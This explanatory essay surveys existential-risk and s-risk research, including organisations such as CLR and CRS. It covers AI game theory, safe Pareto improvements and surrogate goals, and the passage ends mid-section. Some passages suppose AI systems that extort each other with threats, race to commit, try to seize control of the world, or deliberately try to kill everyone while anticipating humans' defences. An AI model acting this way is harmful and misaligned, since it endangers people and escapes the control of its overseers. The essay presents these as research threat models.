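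Ćirković and colleagues give the example of an enormous eruption that has a 50% chance of happening in any million years and a 90% chance of killing everyone if it happens. Among 1,000 planets like Earth, eruptions would strike 500 over a million years, and people would survive on 50 of those. Of the 550 planets that still had people, only 50, or one in eleven, would have had an eruption. The true chance is one in two, 5.5 times as high. If the eruption always killed everyone, no survivor would ever find evidence of one, so Ćirković and colleagues concluded that history is no guide at all to the probability of such events.

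In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), the philosopher Teruji Thomas accepts the arithmetic but thinks it addresses the wrong question. The arithmetic assumes a known chance of eruption and predicts what survivors will observe, whereas real survivors know what they have observed and must estimate the chance. Thomas argues that they must also treat their long survival as evidence that eruptions are rare. He concludes that the two effects cancel out, so the observed frequency is a good estimate after all.

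Suppose there are a million dangerous planets, where the chance of an eruption is one in two per period, and a million safer ones, where it is one in eleven. After eleven periods, people survive on about 1,400 of the dangerous planets, about 540 of which have had exactly one eruption. People also survive on about 390,000 of the safer planets, about 39,000 of which have had exactly one. Someone who finds a single eruption in their planet's past is therefore about 70 times as likely to be on a safer planet as on a dangerous one. Survivors on dangerous planets see deceptively few eruptions, as Ćirković and colleagues said, but they are a very small share of all survivors.

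Thomas compares the situation to tossing a coin near a dog that sometimes barks when it sees heads. If the dog never barks, that suggests there were few heads, but anyone who has counted the heads learns nothing more about the coin from the silence. Similarly, people who know how many eruptions there have been learn nothing more about the chance of an eruption from the fact that none was fatal.

A defender of the anthropic shadow could reply that the coin-tosser's existence never depended on the coin. Thomas answers with a Martian who studies Earth's history from a safe distance. The Martian and a human can know all the same facts about Earth's eruptions and differ only in which of the two they are, so it is hard to see why learning "I am the human" should teach anyone anything about volcanoes. Philosophers disagree about how to reason from facts about one's own identity, and Thomas expects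 this step to be controversial. Still, the burden of proof now seems to be on those who want to correct for the shadow. The forum post *Against Anthropic Shadow* also defends the simple method, though its author admits a high chance of having missed something.

If Thomas is right, the limits on the risk of natural extinction are more secure than Snyder-Beattie and colleagues thought. They tested how much their limits would change if corrected for the time humans needed to develop science. If that development depended on a single chance event, the one-in-14,000 limit would loosen by a factor of about 1.2 at most. If it always took 200,000 years, the whole record of human survival would be worthless as evidence, though they considered such a fixed timetable implausible. Thomas argues that neither correction is needed, because the fact that humans survived long enough to do science is itself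 evidence of low risk.

### When the calculation may be wrong

Scientists sometimes conclude that a disaster has less than one chance in a billion of happening. In Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, the warning is that such a figure holds only if the argument behind it is sound. The full probability has two parts:

P(disaster) = P(disaster if the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if the argument is flawed) × P(flawed)

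Suppose a report estimates the risk of a disaster at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a one in a thousand chance that the report contains a serious flaw, and a one in a thousand chance of disaster if it does. The chance that the report is flawed and the disaster happens is then 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million. The reader's estimate of the risk should therefore be about a thousand times higher than the report's, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake.

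A statistical study of medical journals suggested that they would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if all received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals, so an error rate of one in a thousand is not a pessimistic guess. Experts also make mistakes when the stakes are high. In 1954 American scientists expected a hydrogen bomb test to yield 4 to 8 megatons. It yielded 15 because they had overlooked the contribution of one form of lithium, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

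Ord and colleagues applied their method to particle accelerators, which some people feared might destroy the Earth. One analysis put the risk of a particular disaster at an American accelerator below two in a billion a year. The argument had about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error was about 0.3%, far larger than the estimated risk.

The paper also cites an actual flaw. The accelerator had run for five years before Max Tegmark and Bostrom noticed that its safety argument ignored the anthropic shadow. But if Thomas is right, their correction was the mistake. Either way, some very able people reasoned wrongly, which supports the paper's main point.

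The method can't measure how dangerous an experiment is, because nobody knows the chance of disaster if the argument fails. In the example above, lowering that chance from one in a thousand to one in a million reduces the total risk to two in a billion, only twice the report's figure. Ord and colleagues concede that this chance is the hardest number to estimate. They recommend adding independent arguments, so that a disaster would require all of them to fail. A 2008 safety study of the Large Hadron Collider did this for black holes. It argued that they would evaporate, that any that didn't could not lose their electric charge, and that if they could lose it, they would either grow too slowly to matter or already have destroyed certain stars that astronomers can still see.

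### Prevention, response and resilience

*Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) describes three layers of defence. Prevention stops a catastrophe from starting, response stops it from becoming global, and resilience keeps some people alive and able to rebuild if it does become global.

The probability of extinction from a hazard is the product of the chances that it gets through each layer of defence. If a dangerous epidemic has a 10% chance of starting, a 20% chance of then spreading worldwide and, if it does, a 1% chance of killing everyone, the probability of extinction is 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.01, or one in 5,000. Halving any of the three chances halves that probability, so a government should ask which one it can halve most cheaply. Because the easiest improvements to any layer run out, a large enough budget should usually cover all three.

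Some hazards leave little to do at one stage. A big asteroid does global damage at once, so Cotton-Barratt and colleagues would spend money on deflecting it and securing food supplies, and little on the stage between. An AI system that deliberately tried to kill everyone could anticipate people's plans for survival, which would weaken defences at the last stage. This helps explain why groups that worry about AI put so much effort into prevention.

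The model treats each hazard separately, although defences against one can weaken defences against another. For example, travel restrictions during a pandemic might slow research on a cure. A regional war might never threaten extinction itself, but could destroy the international cooperation that every layer of defence depends on.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People can't put a ball back once they have drawn it.

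Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". This is the world's current condition, in which states can't reliably stop individuals from committing terrible crimes, no institution can reliably solve global problems, and people have a wide range of motives, including, in a few cases, a wish to destroy. Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global output that lasts over a decade. The hypothesis therefore covers many disasters that are not existential.

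Bostrom's main example is a world in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Even if only one person in ten million wanted to use one, that would be about 800 people. Bostrom also describes technologies that would give ordinary leaders a reason to do terrible things, such as a way to destroy an enemy's whole nuclear arsenal in a surprise attack. In other cases, the harm comes from millions of people who each do a little damage, as with a much worse version of global warming. An invention could also be dangerous in a way nobody foresaw, like a physics experiment that destroys the planet.

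There are four possible ways to make a vulnerable world safe: restrict technology, change people's motives, police everyone extremely effectively, or govern the world effectively. Bostrom considers the first two unpromising as general solutions. He thinks protecting against every invention like the easy bomb would require constant surveillance of everyone on Earth.

Such a system could itself be an existential risk, since a dictator who controlled it might never lose power. Bostrom thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis is false, but he doesn't claim that it is true or that it settles whether to build such a system. The economist Robin Hanson objects in a blog post, also called *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, that nobody has produced data showing that small groups can do more and more damage with guns, germs or computers. Hanson also worries that extreme cases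 are a bad basis for policy. The lack of data is a serious problem for anyone who says the world is already becoming more vulnerable. It matters less to Bostrom's hypothesis, which has no time limit, but this also means that no run of safe inventions could refute the hypothesis.

### How to stop an AI race

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argues that the world should halt the development of superintelligence, the strongest practical conclusion any of these groups has drawn. It originally aimed to speed up the creation of AI smarter than humans, but turned to alignment when Yudkowsky realised that such a system might not share human values. By 2020, according to MIRI, its leaders no longer expected their own research or anyone else's to succeed in time.

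MIRI's technical governance team now studies how a halt to AI development could work. It has asked whether inspectors could monitor the computing power that companies use to train advanced AI. In 2025 it published a research agenda for building an "off switch". At the end of that year, MIRI said the team was only beginning to work on details, such as how to make chips report their use in a tamper-proof way and what laws would require this. MIRI's *Announcing* (2026) lists six new papers by the team for a workshop on technical AI governance at a machine-learning conference.

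The programme depends on MIRI's prediction that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. Someone who puts the chance at 10% could still support a halt based on Bostrom's 2003 totalist argument for putting safety before speed. The probability matters more to people who care mainly about those now alive.

### Many hazards or one

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge has studied AI, biology, the environment and nuclear weapons, and pays particular attention to how disasters spread. In 2018 Shahar Avin and colleagues at the centre classified catastrophes by which of 45 critical systems they damage, how they spread and why people fail to stop them. In 2021 Lara Mani and colleagues at CSER argued that even moderate volcanic eruptions could cause a global disaster if they struck near busy shipping lanes or undersea cables. A limit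 derived from the survival of early humans is of little use for estimating this risk, which depends on modern infrastructure.

The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI) has an equally broad research agenda, though it is much smaller. Baum has studied how a country might mistake a small asteroid for a nuclear attack and retaliate. The institute's 2026 work on militaries, democracy and corruption concerns conditions that could weaken defences against many hazards at once.

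The Future of Life Institute (FLI) has funded research on the effects of nuclear war but now concentrates on advanced AI. Since 2024 it has published an index in which outside experts grade the leading AI companies on safety.

Judging by their budgets, AI almost certainly receives most of the money spent by MIRI, FLI and GCRI. MIRI, which works only on AI, expected to spend about $7.1 million in 2025, less than a sixth of FLI's spending that year, and GCRI is smaller still. The exact share for each hazard can't be calculated from these totals because they don't separate out FLI's spending on biology or nuclear war.

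Ord's 2020 book *The Precipice* offers a reason for such a tilt. Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next century at about one in ten from AI, one in 30 from engineered pandemics, and one in 1,000 each from nuclear war and climate change. AI accounts for more than half of Ord's total estimate of one in six. These numbers are personal judgements, and there is no record to check them against, as there is for natural extinction. Another reason is that climate change receives far more attention from governments and scientists than AI safety does, so an extra researcher may make less difference on climate change.

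### Comparing causes and minds

Rethink Priorities, an American research organisation, takes a wider view than the other groups by asking whether money should go to existential risk at all, or to global health or animal welfare instead. In 2023 it released a model that lets users compare projects in all three areas under their own assumptions. In the model, the case for existential-risk work depends heavily on the user's attitude to risk, and the model doesn't settle which attitude is right. A project that will probably achieve nothing but might save an enormous future ranks well if users maximise expected value, but much lower if they want to be reasonably sure of making a difference, in which case campaigns to improve the lives of farmed hens often rank higher.

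Such comparisons become harder if AI systems can have experiences that matter morally. In January 2026 researchers at Rethink Priorities published the first results of their Digital Consciousness Model, which combines evidence from many competing theories of consciousness. They found that the evidence was against consciousness in the language models of 2024, though not decisively, and much more strongly against it in simpler programs. The result depends on how much weight each theory gets, and those weights come from expert opinion. Newer systems have also overtaken the ones the researchers assessed.

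### Better futures

Forethought, where MacAskill works, studies what happens if humanity survives. He argued in a 2025 essay series that people who care about the long-run future have paid too much attention to survival and too little to how good the future will be.

In this argument, the expected value of the future is the chance that humanity survives multiplied by the value of the future if it does. Suppose the chance of survival is 80%, and a surviving civilisation would on average achieve only 10 points out of a possible 100. The expected value is 0.8 × 10, or 8 points. Removing all risk of extinction would raise it to 10, a gain of 2 points. Making the future as good as possible, while leaving the risk unchanged, would raise it to 80, a gain of 72 points, which is 36 times as large.

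A rich and peaceful civilisation could score as low as 10 if a single moral mistake is enough to lose most of the possible value. For example, it might treat its human citizens well but treat its digital minds as property. MacAskill thinks that such mistakes are likely and that many people would not notice them. Forethought has chosen to expand into subjects, from AI-enabled coups to space governance, where decisions made soon might become very hard to reverse.

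The example depends on the low score. If a surviving civilisation would achieve 80 points instead of 10, the expected value would be 64, and removing all extinction risk would add 16 points, the same as perfecting the future. People will give a surviving civilisation a high score if they think that a happy, free society on Earth already has most of the value a future could have, or if they expect people with enough time and freedom to work out what is right. Those who think that value keeps growing with the number of happy lives have more reason to accept MacAskill's low score, because on their view a civilisation that uses the galaxy's resources badly loses a great deal of value.

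Improving the distant future may also be much harder than preventing extinction, because later generations can repeal a good law, whereas extinction is permanent. In the original example, preventing one percentage point of extinction risk is worth 0.1 points. A reform that would raise the future's score from 10 to 20 if it lasted would add 8 points, so it is worth more than preventing that risk only if its chance of lasting exceeds about 1.25%. MacAskill expects advanced AI to make some institutions and values last far longer than any in the past, which would make such a reform more likely to last. But mistakes would also last longer, including those of well-meaning reformers who were wrong about what a good future is.

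Part of the disagreement with Bostrom is over the definition of "existential catastrophe". A civilisation stuck for ever at 10 points out of 100 has lost most of its potential, so by Bostrom's definition it has already suffered one. The argument challenges people who work only on extinction more than it challenges Bostrom. It can also appeal to people with suffering-focused views who think survival is bad on balance, because they too value making the future better.

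## How the suffering-focused groups grew and how small they are

Brian Tomasik, a data scientist who once worked at Microsoft, wrote about vast future suffering before any organisation existed to study it. In a 2009 paper, he argued that wild animals far outnumber farmed ones and that animal advocates should pay more attention to their suffering. In a 2011 essay, he argued that settling space would probably increase total suffering. He advised readers not to oppose other people's hopes of space travel, but to work on making such a future good if it came. Both main suffering-focused groups still take roughly this position.

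### From volunteers to a charity

Those two pieces are the earliest entries in *Research*, the publication list of the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR). CLR began in July 2013 as the Foundational Research Institute, according to the EA Forum's *Center on Long-Term Risk*. Volunteers did all the work that year, and the institute spent nothing. In 2014 it spent $28,422. Two Swiss groups that later became the Effective Altruism Foundation ran its activities in 2015, and it remained a project of the foundation for six more years.

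The institute took its present name in March 2020 and became an independent charity in London at the end of 2021. According to Center on Long-Term Risk's *Annual report and financial statements* (2024), its Swiss parent foundation began liquidation in 2024 and transferred donations to CLR to support its work.

Jonas Vollmer, who co-founded CLR in 2013, later co-founded Macroscopic Ventures, a Swiss non-profit that funds CLR and has taken CLR's advice on grants.

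### Naming s-risks

The term "s-risk" dates from 2016, when the institute published an essay by David Althaus and Lukas Gloor on reducing astronomical suffering. The two definitions in circulation are probably earlier and later versions of the essay's definition. Baumann's 2017 FAQ cites the essay for the comparison to past suffering, while a 2023 introduction cites it for the phrase "cosmically significant amounts".

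The term spread in 2017. Max Daniel, speaking for the institute, gave a talk called "S-risks: Why they are the worst existential risks, and how to prevent them" at an effective altruism conference in Boston. That year Kaj Sotala and Gloor published a paper arguing that s-risks were comparable to extinction in severity and probability, and that superintelligent AI could cause or prevent them. The institute's list has 21 entries for 2017, more than for any other year.

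### From ethics to experiments

The list has 140 entries, most of them labelled by subject. The table counts each entry once and combines two labels, multi-agent systems and safe Pareto improvements, because both concern cooperation and conflict between AI systems.

| Subject | 2009–2018 | 2019–2024 | 2025–2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics | 24 | 1 | 0 |
| Priorities and macrostrategy | 22 | 9 | 1 |
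| AI forecasting | 5 | 7 | 0 |
| Decision theory | 5 | 7 | 1 |
| Cooperation and conflict between AI systems | 4 | 19 | 7 |
| Character and motives of language models | 0 | 1 | 14 |
| Other or unlabelled | 6 | 7 | 0 |
| Total | 66 | 51 | 23 |

Up to 2018, 46 of the 66 entries were on ethics or strategy, including essays on whether happiness can outweigh suffering, how to spread moral values and whether simple computer programs might be conscious. The only entry labelled as ethics since then is Gloor's 2020 series of essays against moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone thinks.

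Game theory became the largest subject. Jesse Clifton led a research group that took the economist's question of why two sides fight when both would gain from a deal and applied it to AI systems. Forecasting was the other new interest, but all seven forecasting entries in the middle column date from 2019 to 2021. Daniel Kokotajlo wrote most of them, including a detailed imagined history of AI up to 2026. The group was so small that his move to OpenAI early in 2022 seems to have ended this line of research.

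The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) began testing language models in 2022, according to its review of that year, but this became its main activity only in 2025. CLR's *2025 Plans* explains that many of the best technical ways to reduce s-risks would have to go through AI companies, government AI safety institutes and other safety researchers. CLR wanted a reputation with these groups, so it looked for experimental work they would recognise as useful. It chose to study how models acquire a character, after also considering how they behave in long interactions with one another and how they could help with strategy research.

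The change has been a success by number of publications. Fourteen of the 23 entries since the start of 2025 are about the character and motives of models, and one appeared in *Nature*. But a short forum post counts the same as a journal paper, and CLR's staff wrote several of the papers with larger teams of outside researchers.

The institute has been slower to act on an older goal. In 2016 it wrote that it would eventually have to shift its focus from research to an intervention aimed directly at improving the world. By 2025 its staff were starting to draft policies to propose to AI companies.

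### Money and staff

CLR was short of money at the end of 2022 and cut its planned budget for 2023 by 30%. Staff took voluntary pay cuts, which helped stretch its funds to six months. Its finances soon recovered. The Charity Commission's register entry, *Center on Long-Term Risk*, shows that CLR had an income of £3.04 million in 2023, about £1 million more than it spent.

In 2024 CLR's income fell to £2.31 million while its spending rose to £2.36 million, or about $3 million. The Future of Life Institute spent about 15 times as much in 2025. CLR spent £857,000 on staff, little more than a third of its total, and £717,000 on rent, maintenance and end-of-lease repairs. It gave up its office lease at the end of the year, so the 2024 total probably overstates its current running costs. Grants supplied 92% of its donated income, which leaves it dependent on a few institutions.

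Clifton stepped down as executive director in January 2025. Tristan Cook became managing director and Mia Taylor research director, but Taylor left in August. Cook stayed on, with Niels Warncke leading the experiments. Clifton and Taylor are now both trustees.

The Center on Long-Term Risk wanted another $400,000 to reach its target budget for 2026, according to its *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025). The money would help it hire up to four researchers and a community coordinator, pay for computing and keep a year's spending in reserve.

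The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) had 17 employees in 2024, according to the official register. In late 2026 its team has nine people. Of the six who are researchers, four work on experiments and two do conceptual research. One of those two, Anthony DiGiovanni, leads the work on preventing conflict between AI systems. In the summer of 2026, CLR staff described progress on that work as "bottlenecked by our very limited capacity".

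### Finding and training researchers

No one can take a degree in s-risks, so CLR trains many of its own researchers, mainly through a summer fellowship. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Work with us* describes the fellowship as eight paid weeks in London with a mentor. It has taken 65 fellows since 2020. CLR took 14 in 2021 and about ten in each of the next three years. In 2025 it received a record number of applications but took only four fellows, so that each would get good supervision. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026* (2026) reports eight fellows, six of them working on language models.

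The fellowship has supplied much of CLR's leadership, including DiGiovanni (a fellow in 2020), Cook (2021), Taylor (2022) and Warncke (2024). But most fellows go elsewhere, which CLR presents as a benefit to the wider field, since some have joined other AI safety groups. Daniel Tan joined the staff from the 2025 fellowship but is no longer on the team.

There are also shorter courses for people who know less about the subject. In early 2024 an online course on s-risks had 23 participants, who met in discussion groups over six weeks. In 2026 CLR added a reading course on its conflict research and began to fund affiliates, who pursue their own projects. Its team page now lists four affiliates.

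Recruitment is slow even when staff work hard at it. In 2022, CLR staff spoke or met with more than 150 people who might contribute, held a retreat for 33, and guessed that five to ten of their new contacts could be really valuable. They called the community's growth "modest" and said that their caution in discussing s-risks limited how they could reach people. CLR then had to cut back this work in 2024 and 2025 because staff left.

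CLR also funds people outside the organisation. Center on Long-Term Risk's *CLR Fund* lists 46 grants since 2018, worth about $1.6 million in all. The largest, $251,060, went to the University of Michigan in 2021 for research on bargaining between AI systems. Many other grants paid for a promising person's degree or living costs. DiGiovanni, for example, received $83,000 for graduate study in statistics before leading CLR's conflict research.

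This source of money has almost dried up. The fund has made only three grants since the start of 2025, worth about $8,000 together.

### The Center for Reducing Suffering

Tobias Baumann had written some of the institute's best-known work on s-risks before founding the Center for Reducing Suffering (CRS) with Magnus Vinding in 2020. Baumann introduced CRS on the EA Forum as a "new longtermist research organisation" that would take all sentient beings into account. The split was evidently friendly, since Baumann joined CLR's board in December 2021. He is still a trustee and one of the three people who decide on its grants.

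The two groups have divided the subject between them. CLR had almost stopped publishing on ethics by 2020, and CRS has since produced most of the replies to philosophers who criticise suffering-focused views. CRS also publishes free books, including Vinding's *Reasoned Politics* and Baumann's *Avoiding the Worst*, both from 2022. Baumann wrote his because there was no single introduction to s-risks, and he intended it mainly for longtermist effective altruists.

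The Center for Reducing Suffering (CRS) is much smaller than CLR. It has the equivalent of about three full-time staff. Individual donors provide all its funding, according to its *CRS Fundraiser 2025* (2025), which was meant to raise $200,000 for 2026. Half of that would have let CRS keep its key staff, and the full amount would have paid for three full-time posts. CLR spent about 15 times the full amount in 2024.

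In late 2026 CRS was trying to raise $100,000 by March 2027 to hire one or two researchers on AI governance or space governance. It planned to start a working group on s-risks and AI governance in January. It has run an introductory s-risk fellowship since 2024 and a newer online course on suffering-focused ethics. This is a wide range of work for three people, and the new hires would bring CRS closer to the AI work that CLR already does. They would also do some of the policy research the field lacks, since CLR's researchers mostly study AI systems themselves.

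Having no large funder protects CRS from losing most of its income at once. But its fundraising targets are so low that someone could lose their job if one or two donors changed their minds.

### Neighbouring groups

Several other organisations share the concern with suffering or study part of the same problem, though s-risks are not their main subject.

The Organisation for the Prevention of Intense Suffering, which Jonathan Leighton founded, works mostly on suffering that exists today. For example, it campaigns for people in severe pain to have access to morphine. It is connected to the s-risk groups mainly through ideas. Vinding cites Leighton's 2011 book among the works arguing that happiness cannot outweigh extreme suffering.

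The Sentience Institute, an American think tank, studies how people come to care about beings they used to ignore, such as farmed animals and perhaps one day digital minds. If that concern grows, people may be less willing to accept suffering as a by-product of a future economy. In 2024 CLR's fund paid £18,000 towards the final year of Ali Ladak's doctorate on the psychology of these attitudes. Ladak has been a researcher at the institute.

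The Cooperative AI Foundation funds research on how AI systems can cooperate with one another and with people. This research overlaps with CLR's work on conflict, but people can support it without holding any particular view about suffering. The foundation has helped fund CLR's experiments on whether certain kinds of training make models spiteful. CLR says it helped build the field of cooperative AI.

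The suffering-focused groups also have older links with groups that study wild animals. The Wild Animal Initiative grew out of a merger that included a project once housed at the Effective Altruism Foundation, and CLR's fund gave it $39,200 in 2019. The fund's managers didn't think such research served their main priorities, but they approved the grant partly because they had plenty of money and partly because they hoped it would make people more concerned about preventing suffering.

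### How many people work on s-risks

80,000 Hours estimates that fewer than 50 people work explicitly on s-risks. The estimate is undated, but it is consistent with staff lists from late 2026. CLR has nine employees and four affiliates, and CRS has about three full-time posts, which makes about 16 people. The summer's eight fellows bring the total to about 24, and independent researchers and a few academics would add some more.

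The number is low because it includes only people who work explicitly on s-risks. Many of the outside scientists who wrote papers with CLR on language models would probably say that they work on AI safety, as would most researchers on cooperative AI. Far more than 50 people therefore do work that might reduce s-risks, but only a few dozen choose their projects for that reason.

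## Research on preventing conflict between AI systems

In a 2024 research plan, the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) said its main concern was conflict between powerful AI systems in which one of them causes suffering on purpose. An AI whose threat had failed might carry it out so that others would believe its next one. In Baumann's classification, such harm would be an agential s-risk.

In a 2022 series of posts, CLR's researchers gave two reasons why very capable AI systems might fight each other. First, they might fail to avoid a conflict that both would regret, even though war destroys things that both sides want and both would gain by agreeing in advance to whatever division the war would have produced. Second, a conflict that is terrible for humans might do the AIs very little harm. CLR's current theoretical work is mostly about conflicts that the AIs would regret. An AI that positively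 values harming others is a different problem, which CLR has studied partly through experiments on spiteful language models.

CLR set the direction for this research in a 2020 agenda, *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, which it says still influences its priorities. One early approach was to build systems that cooperate by design. In 2020 Clifton and Maxime Riché designed learning algorithms that pursue a shared measure of everyone's welfare and punish partners that deviate from the plan. In two simulated dilemmas, the algorithms cooperated with copies of themselves and avoided exploitation by selfish partners. Unlike CLR's current approach to conflict, this one requires the designers on each side to choose the same measure of welfare, and they may disagree about what is fair.

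### How capable bargainers end up at war

DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* describes two AIs that can each bind a successor to demand 60% of something they both want. If each needs time to check what the other has done, both can lock in the demand before either finds out that the other has done the same.

Suppose the two AIs, Alpha and Beta, are disputing 100 units of computing power. If both insist on 60, they go to war. The war destroys 40 units, and each side has an even chance of winning the remaining 60, so each expects 30. Either would have done better by accepting 40.

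DiGiovanni's *Taboo “equilibrium”* explains why Beta can do worse by waiting to see what Alpha demands. Alpha has a reason to demand more from a rival that looks first, because such a rival probably plans to adapt to what it sees. If Beta looks, it finds a demand for 60 and settles for 40. If it commits blindly to demanding 60, it gets 60 if Alpha gives way and expects 30 if Alpha doesn't. If the chance that Alpha gives way is *p*, Beta's expected payoff from committing blindly is 60*p* + 30(1 − *p*), which is more than 40 if *p* is above one in three. If each AI thinks the other is likely enough to give way, both commit and they fight.

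Beta could also commit to demanding 60 and to lowering that demand if it clashes with Alpha's. This has the same weakness, because Alpha gains by demanding more from any rival that backs down. The result is a commitment race, in which each side hurries to commit before it learns what the other has done. DiGiovanni finds the term helpful in some contexts but loaded, and prefers to spell out what each side believes and expects to gain.

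Game theorists usually predict that rational players will reach a Nash equilibrium, where each player's strategy is the best reply to what the others actually do. That requires the players to predict one another well, but Beta has a reason to stay ignorant. One objection is that advanced AIs could still learn to predict each other from past behaviour. DiGiovanni replies that their earlier dealings may have had much lower stakes, and that each AI will have revised its beliefs since then. This explains well how clever agents could blunder into a war, but DiGiovanni doesn't estimate how often they would, or claim that such conflict is inevitable or even rational.

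### Replacing the war with a simulation

A Pareto improvement makes someone better off and no one worse off. A safe Pareto improvement (SPI) is a change to how agents bargain that, whatever their original strategies were, never leaves any of them worse off and sometimes leaves at least one better off.

In simulated conflict, the AIs bargain as they otherwise would, but if the talks fail, they simulate the war and honour the result. In the example, Alpha and Beta still demand 60 units each, and the talks still fail. The winner of the simulated war takes all 100 units, so at even odds each side expects 50 instead of 30, without having lowered its demand or accepted the other's idea of a fair split.

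AIs could also avoid a war by holding a lottery instead of simulating the conflict. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) gives the example of two parties who would otherwise fight over territory but instead draw lots, with each side's odds equal to its chance of winning the war. A lottery would also avoid the risk that a very detailed simulation might itself contain minds that suffer. Both methods require the AIs to commit credibly to handing over the prize if they lose, instead of starting a real war.

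Humans have occasionally done something similar. DiGiovanni mentions single combat between champions and "counting coup", a custom among Native Americans of the Great Plains in which a warrior could win honour by touching an enemy instead of killing him.

An SPI may leave much of a conflict in place. In another of DiGiovanni's examples, two AIs are negotiating over the values of a more powerful successor. One demands a 50% share, and the other demands 80% and will trigger a doomsday device if it doesn't get it. Under the SPI, they agree that if the talks fail, both will try to seize control without using the device. Both AIs prefer this, but their struggle for control of the world could still be a disaster for humans.

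### Surrogate goals

Another kind of SPI is the surrogate goal, an extra goal that designers add to an agent so that others aim their threats at that goal instead of at what the designers care about. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work at CLR in 2016, and Baumann named it in a blog post the next year.

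Suppose Alpha runs a city's hospitals, and Beta threatens to shut them down unless Alpha hands over 10 units of computing power. Alpha's designers have made it dislike the manufacture of a certain useless metal cube about as much as the closure of a hospital, so Beta can threaten to make cubes instead. Say Alpha gives in to either threat 70% of the time, and Beta would use 5 units to shut down the hospitals or 4.9 to make the cubes. Beta expects 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 5 = 5.5 units from threatening the hospitals and 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 4.9 = 5.53 from threatening to make cubes, so it chooses the cubes. If Alpha refuses, Beta makes the cubes and the hospitals stay open.

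Alpha has to treat threats against the cubes and threats against the hospitals almost identically. If it gave in less often over the cubes, Beta would go back to threatening the hospitals. If it gave in more often, Beta would have a reason to make more threats. DiGiovanni calls Alpha's policy "concession-equivalent" if Alpha is as likely to give in to a surrogate threat as to an equally credible threat against its original goal that would be slightly more burdensome for the threatener to carry out. Designers could widen this difference to compensate threateners for the risk that Alpha doesn't really care about cubes.

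With the surrogate goal, Alpha still gives in to extortion and hands over the 10 units seven times out of ten. The goal helps only in the other three cases.

### The Demand Game

Oesterheld later worked out a more general theory with the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (2021). In one example, two countries both want an oil-rich desert. Each parliament leaves the decision to a commission whose judgement it trusts but can't predict. The commission can demand the desert or yield it, with or without raising an army. Having an army is better whatever the other side does, so by default both countries arm. If both then demand the desert, they fight a devastating war.

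The parliaments can agree to change their instructions, telling the commissions to do without an army, to choose only between demanding and yielding, and to treat a clash of unarmed demands as if it were as bad as war. Each pair in the table lists Aliceland's payoff first and Bobbesia's second.

| What the commissions do | Real payoffs by default, with armies | Payoffs the commissions pursue under the deal | Real payoffs under the deal |
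|---|---|---|---|
| Both demand | −3, −3 | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| Only Aliceland demands | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Only Bobbesia demands | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Both yield | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

Oesterheld and Conitzer assume that the commissions never choose an option that is worse than another no matter what the other side does, and that they play games with the same structure in the same way. The commissions face the same numbers under the deal as before, so they should make the same choices. If those choices would have led to war, they now lead to a harmless clash, and every other result is unchanged.

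If each side in the original game demands the desert with a probability of one in four, war breaks out one time in 16, and the deal would raise each country's expected payoff from 0.75 to 1. The parliaments can see that the deal can't hurt them without knowing these odds. However, they must make each instruction conditional on the other, because a country that disarmed alone could be invaded.

Such deals don't exist in every game and can be hard to find. Oesterheld and Conitzer proved that deciding whether a game has an SPI of this kind is NP-complete, so no known method is fast for all large games. The problem is much easier if the players can create new options that lead to any payoffs the original game allows.

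Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, studied promises that others can check by watching the game. In one version, players promise which real actions will follow from each result of a "token game", which has no meaning in itself, and then announce their moves in it. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, also let the players pay each other. Their example is based on Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. Both get −9 if neither swerves and 3 if both do. If only one swerves, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 5. The token game turns each payoff *v* into 0.5*v* + 2.5, so −9 becomes −2, 1 becomes 3, 3 becomes 4, and 5 stays the same. No outcome becomes worse for either player, and neither has a new reason to play differently.

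The extra value in this example comes from an option that gives the first driver 8 and the second nothing, and that the second driver would normally never choose. If the first driver then pays the second 3, they end up with 5 and 3. In tests on randomly generated games, payments made SPIs substantially more common and more valuable than earlier methods did. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) extends the theory to an outsider who must choose which of two games other people will play.

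### Programs that renegotiate

The parliaments in the Demand Game have no idea how their commissions will play. A real AI would probably have some idea of what its rival will do, and might prefer to gamble on that prediction. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé therefore asked whether agents that try to maximise their expected payoff would still choose an SPI.

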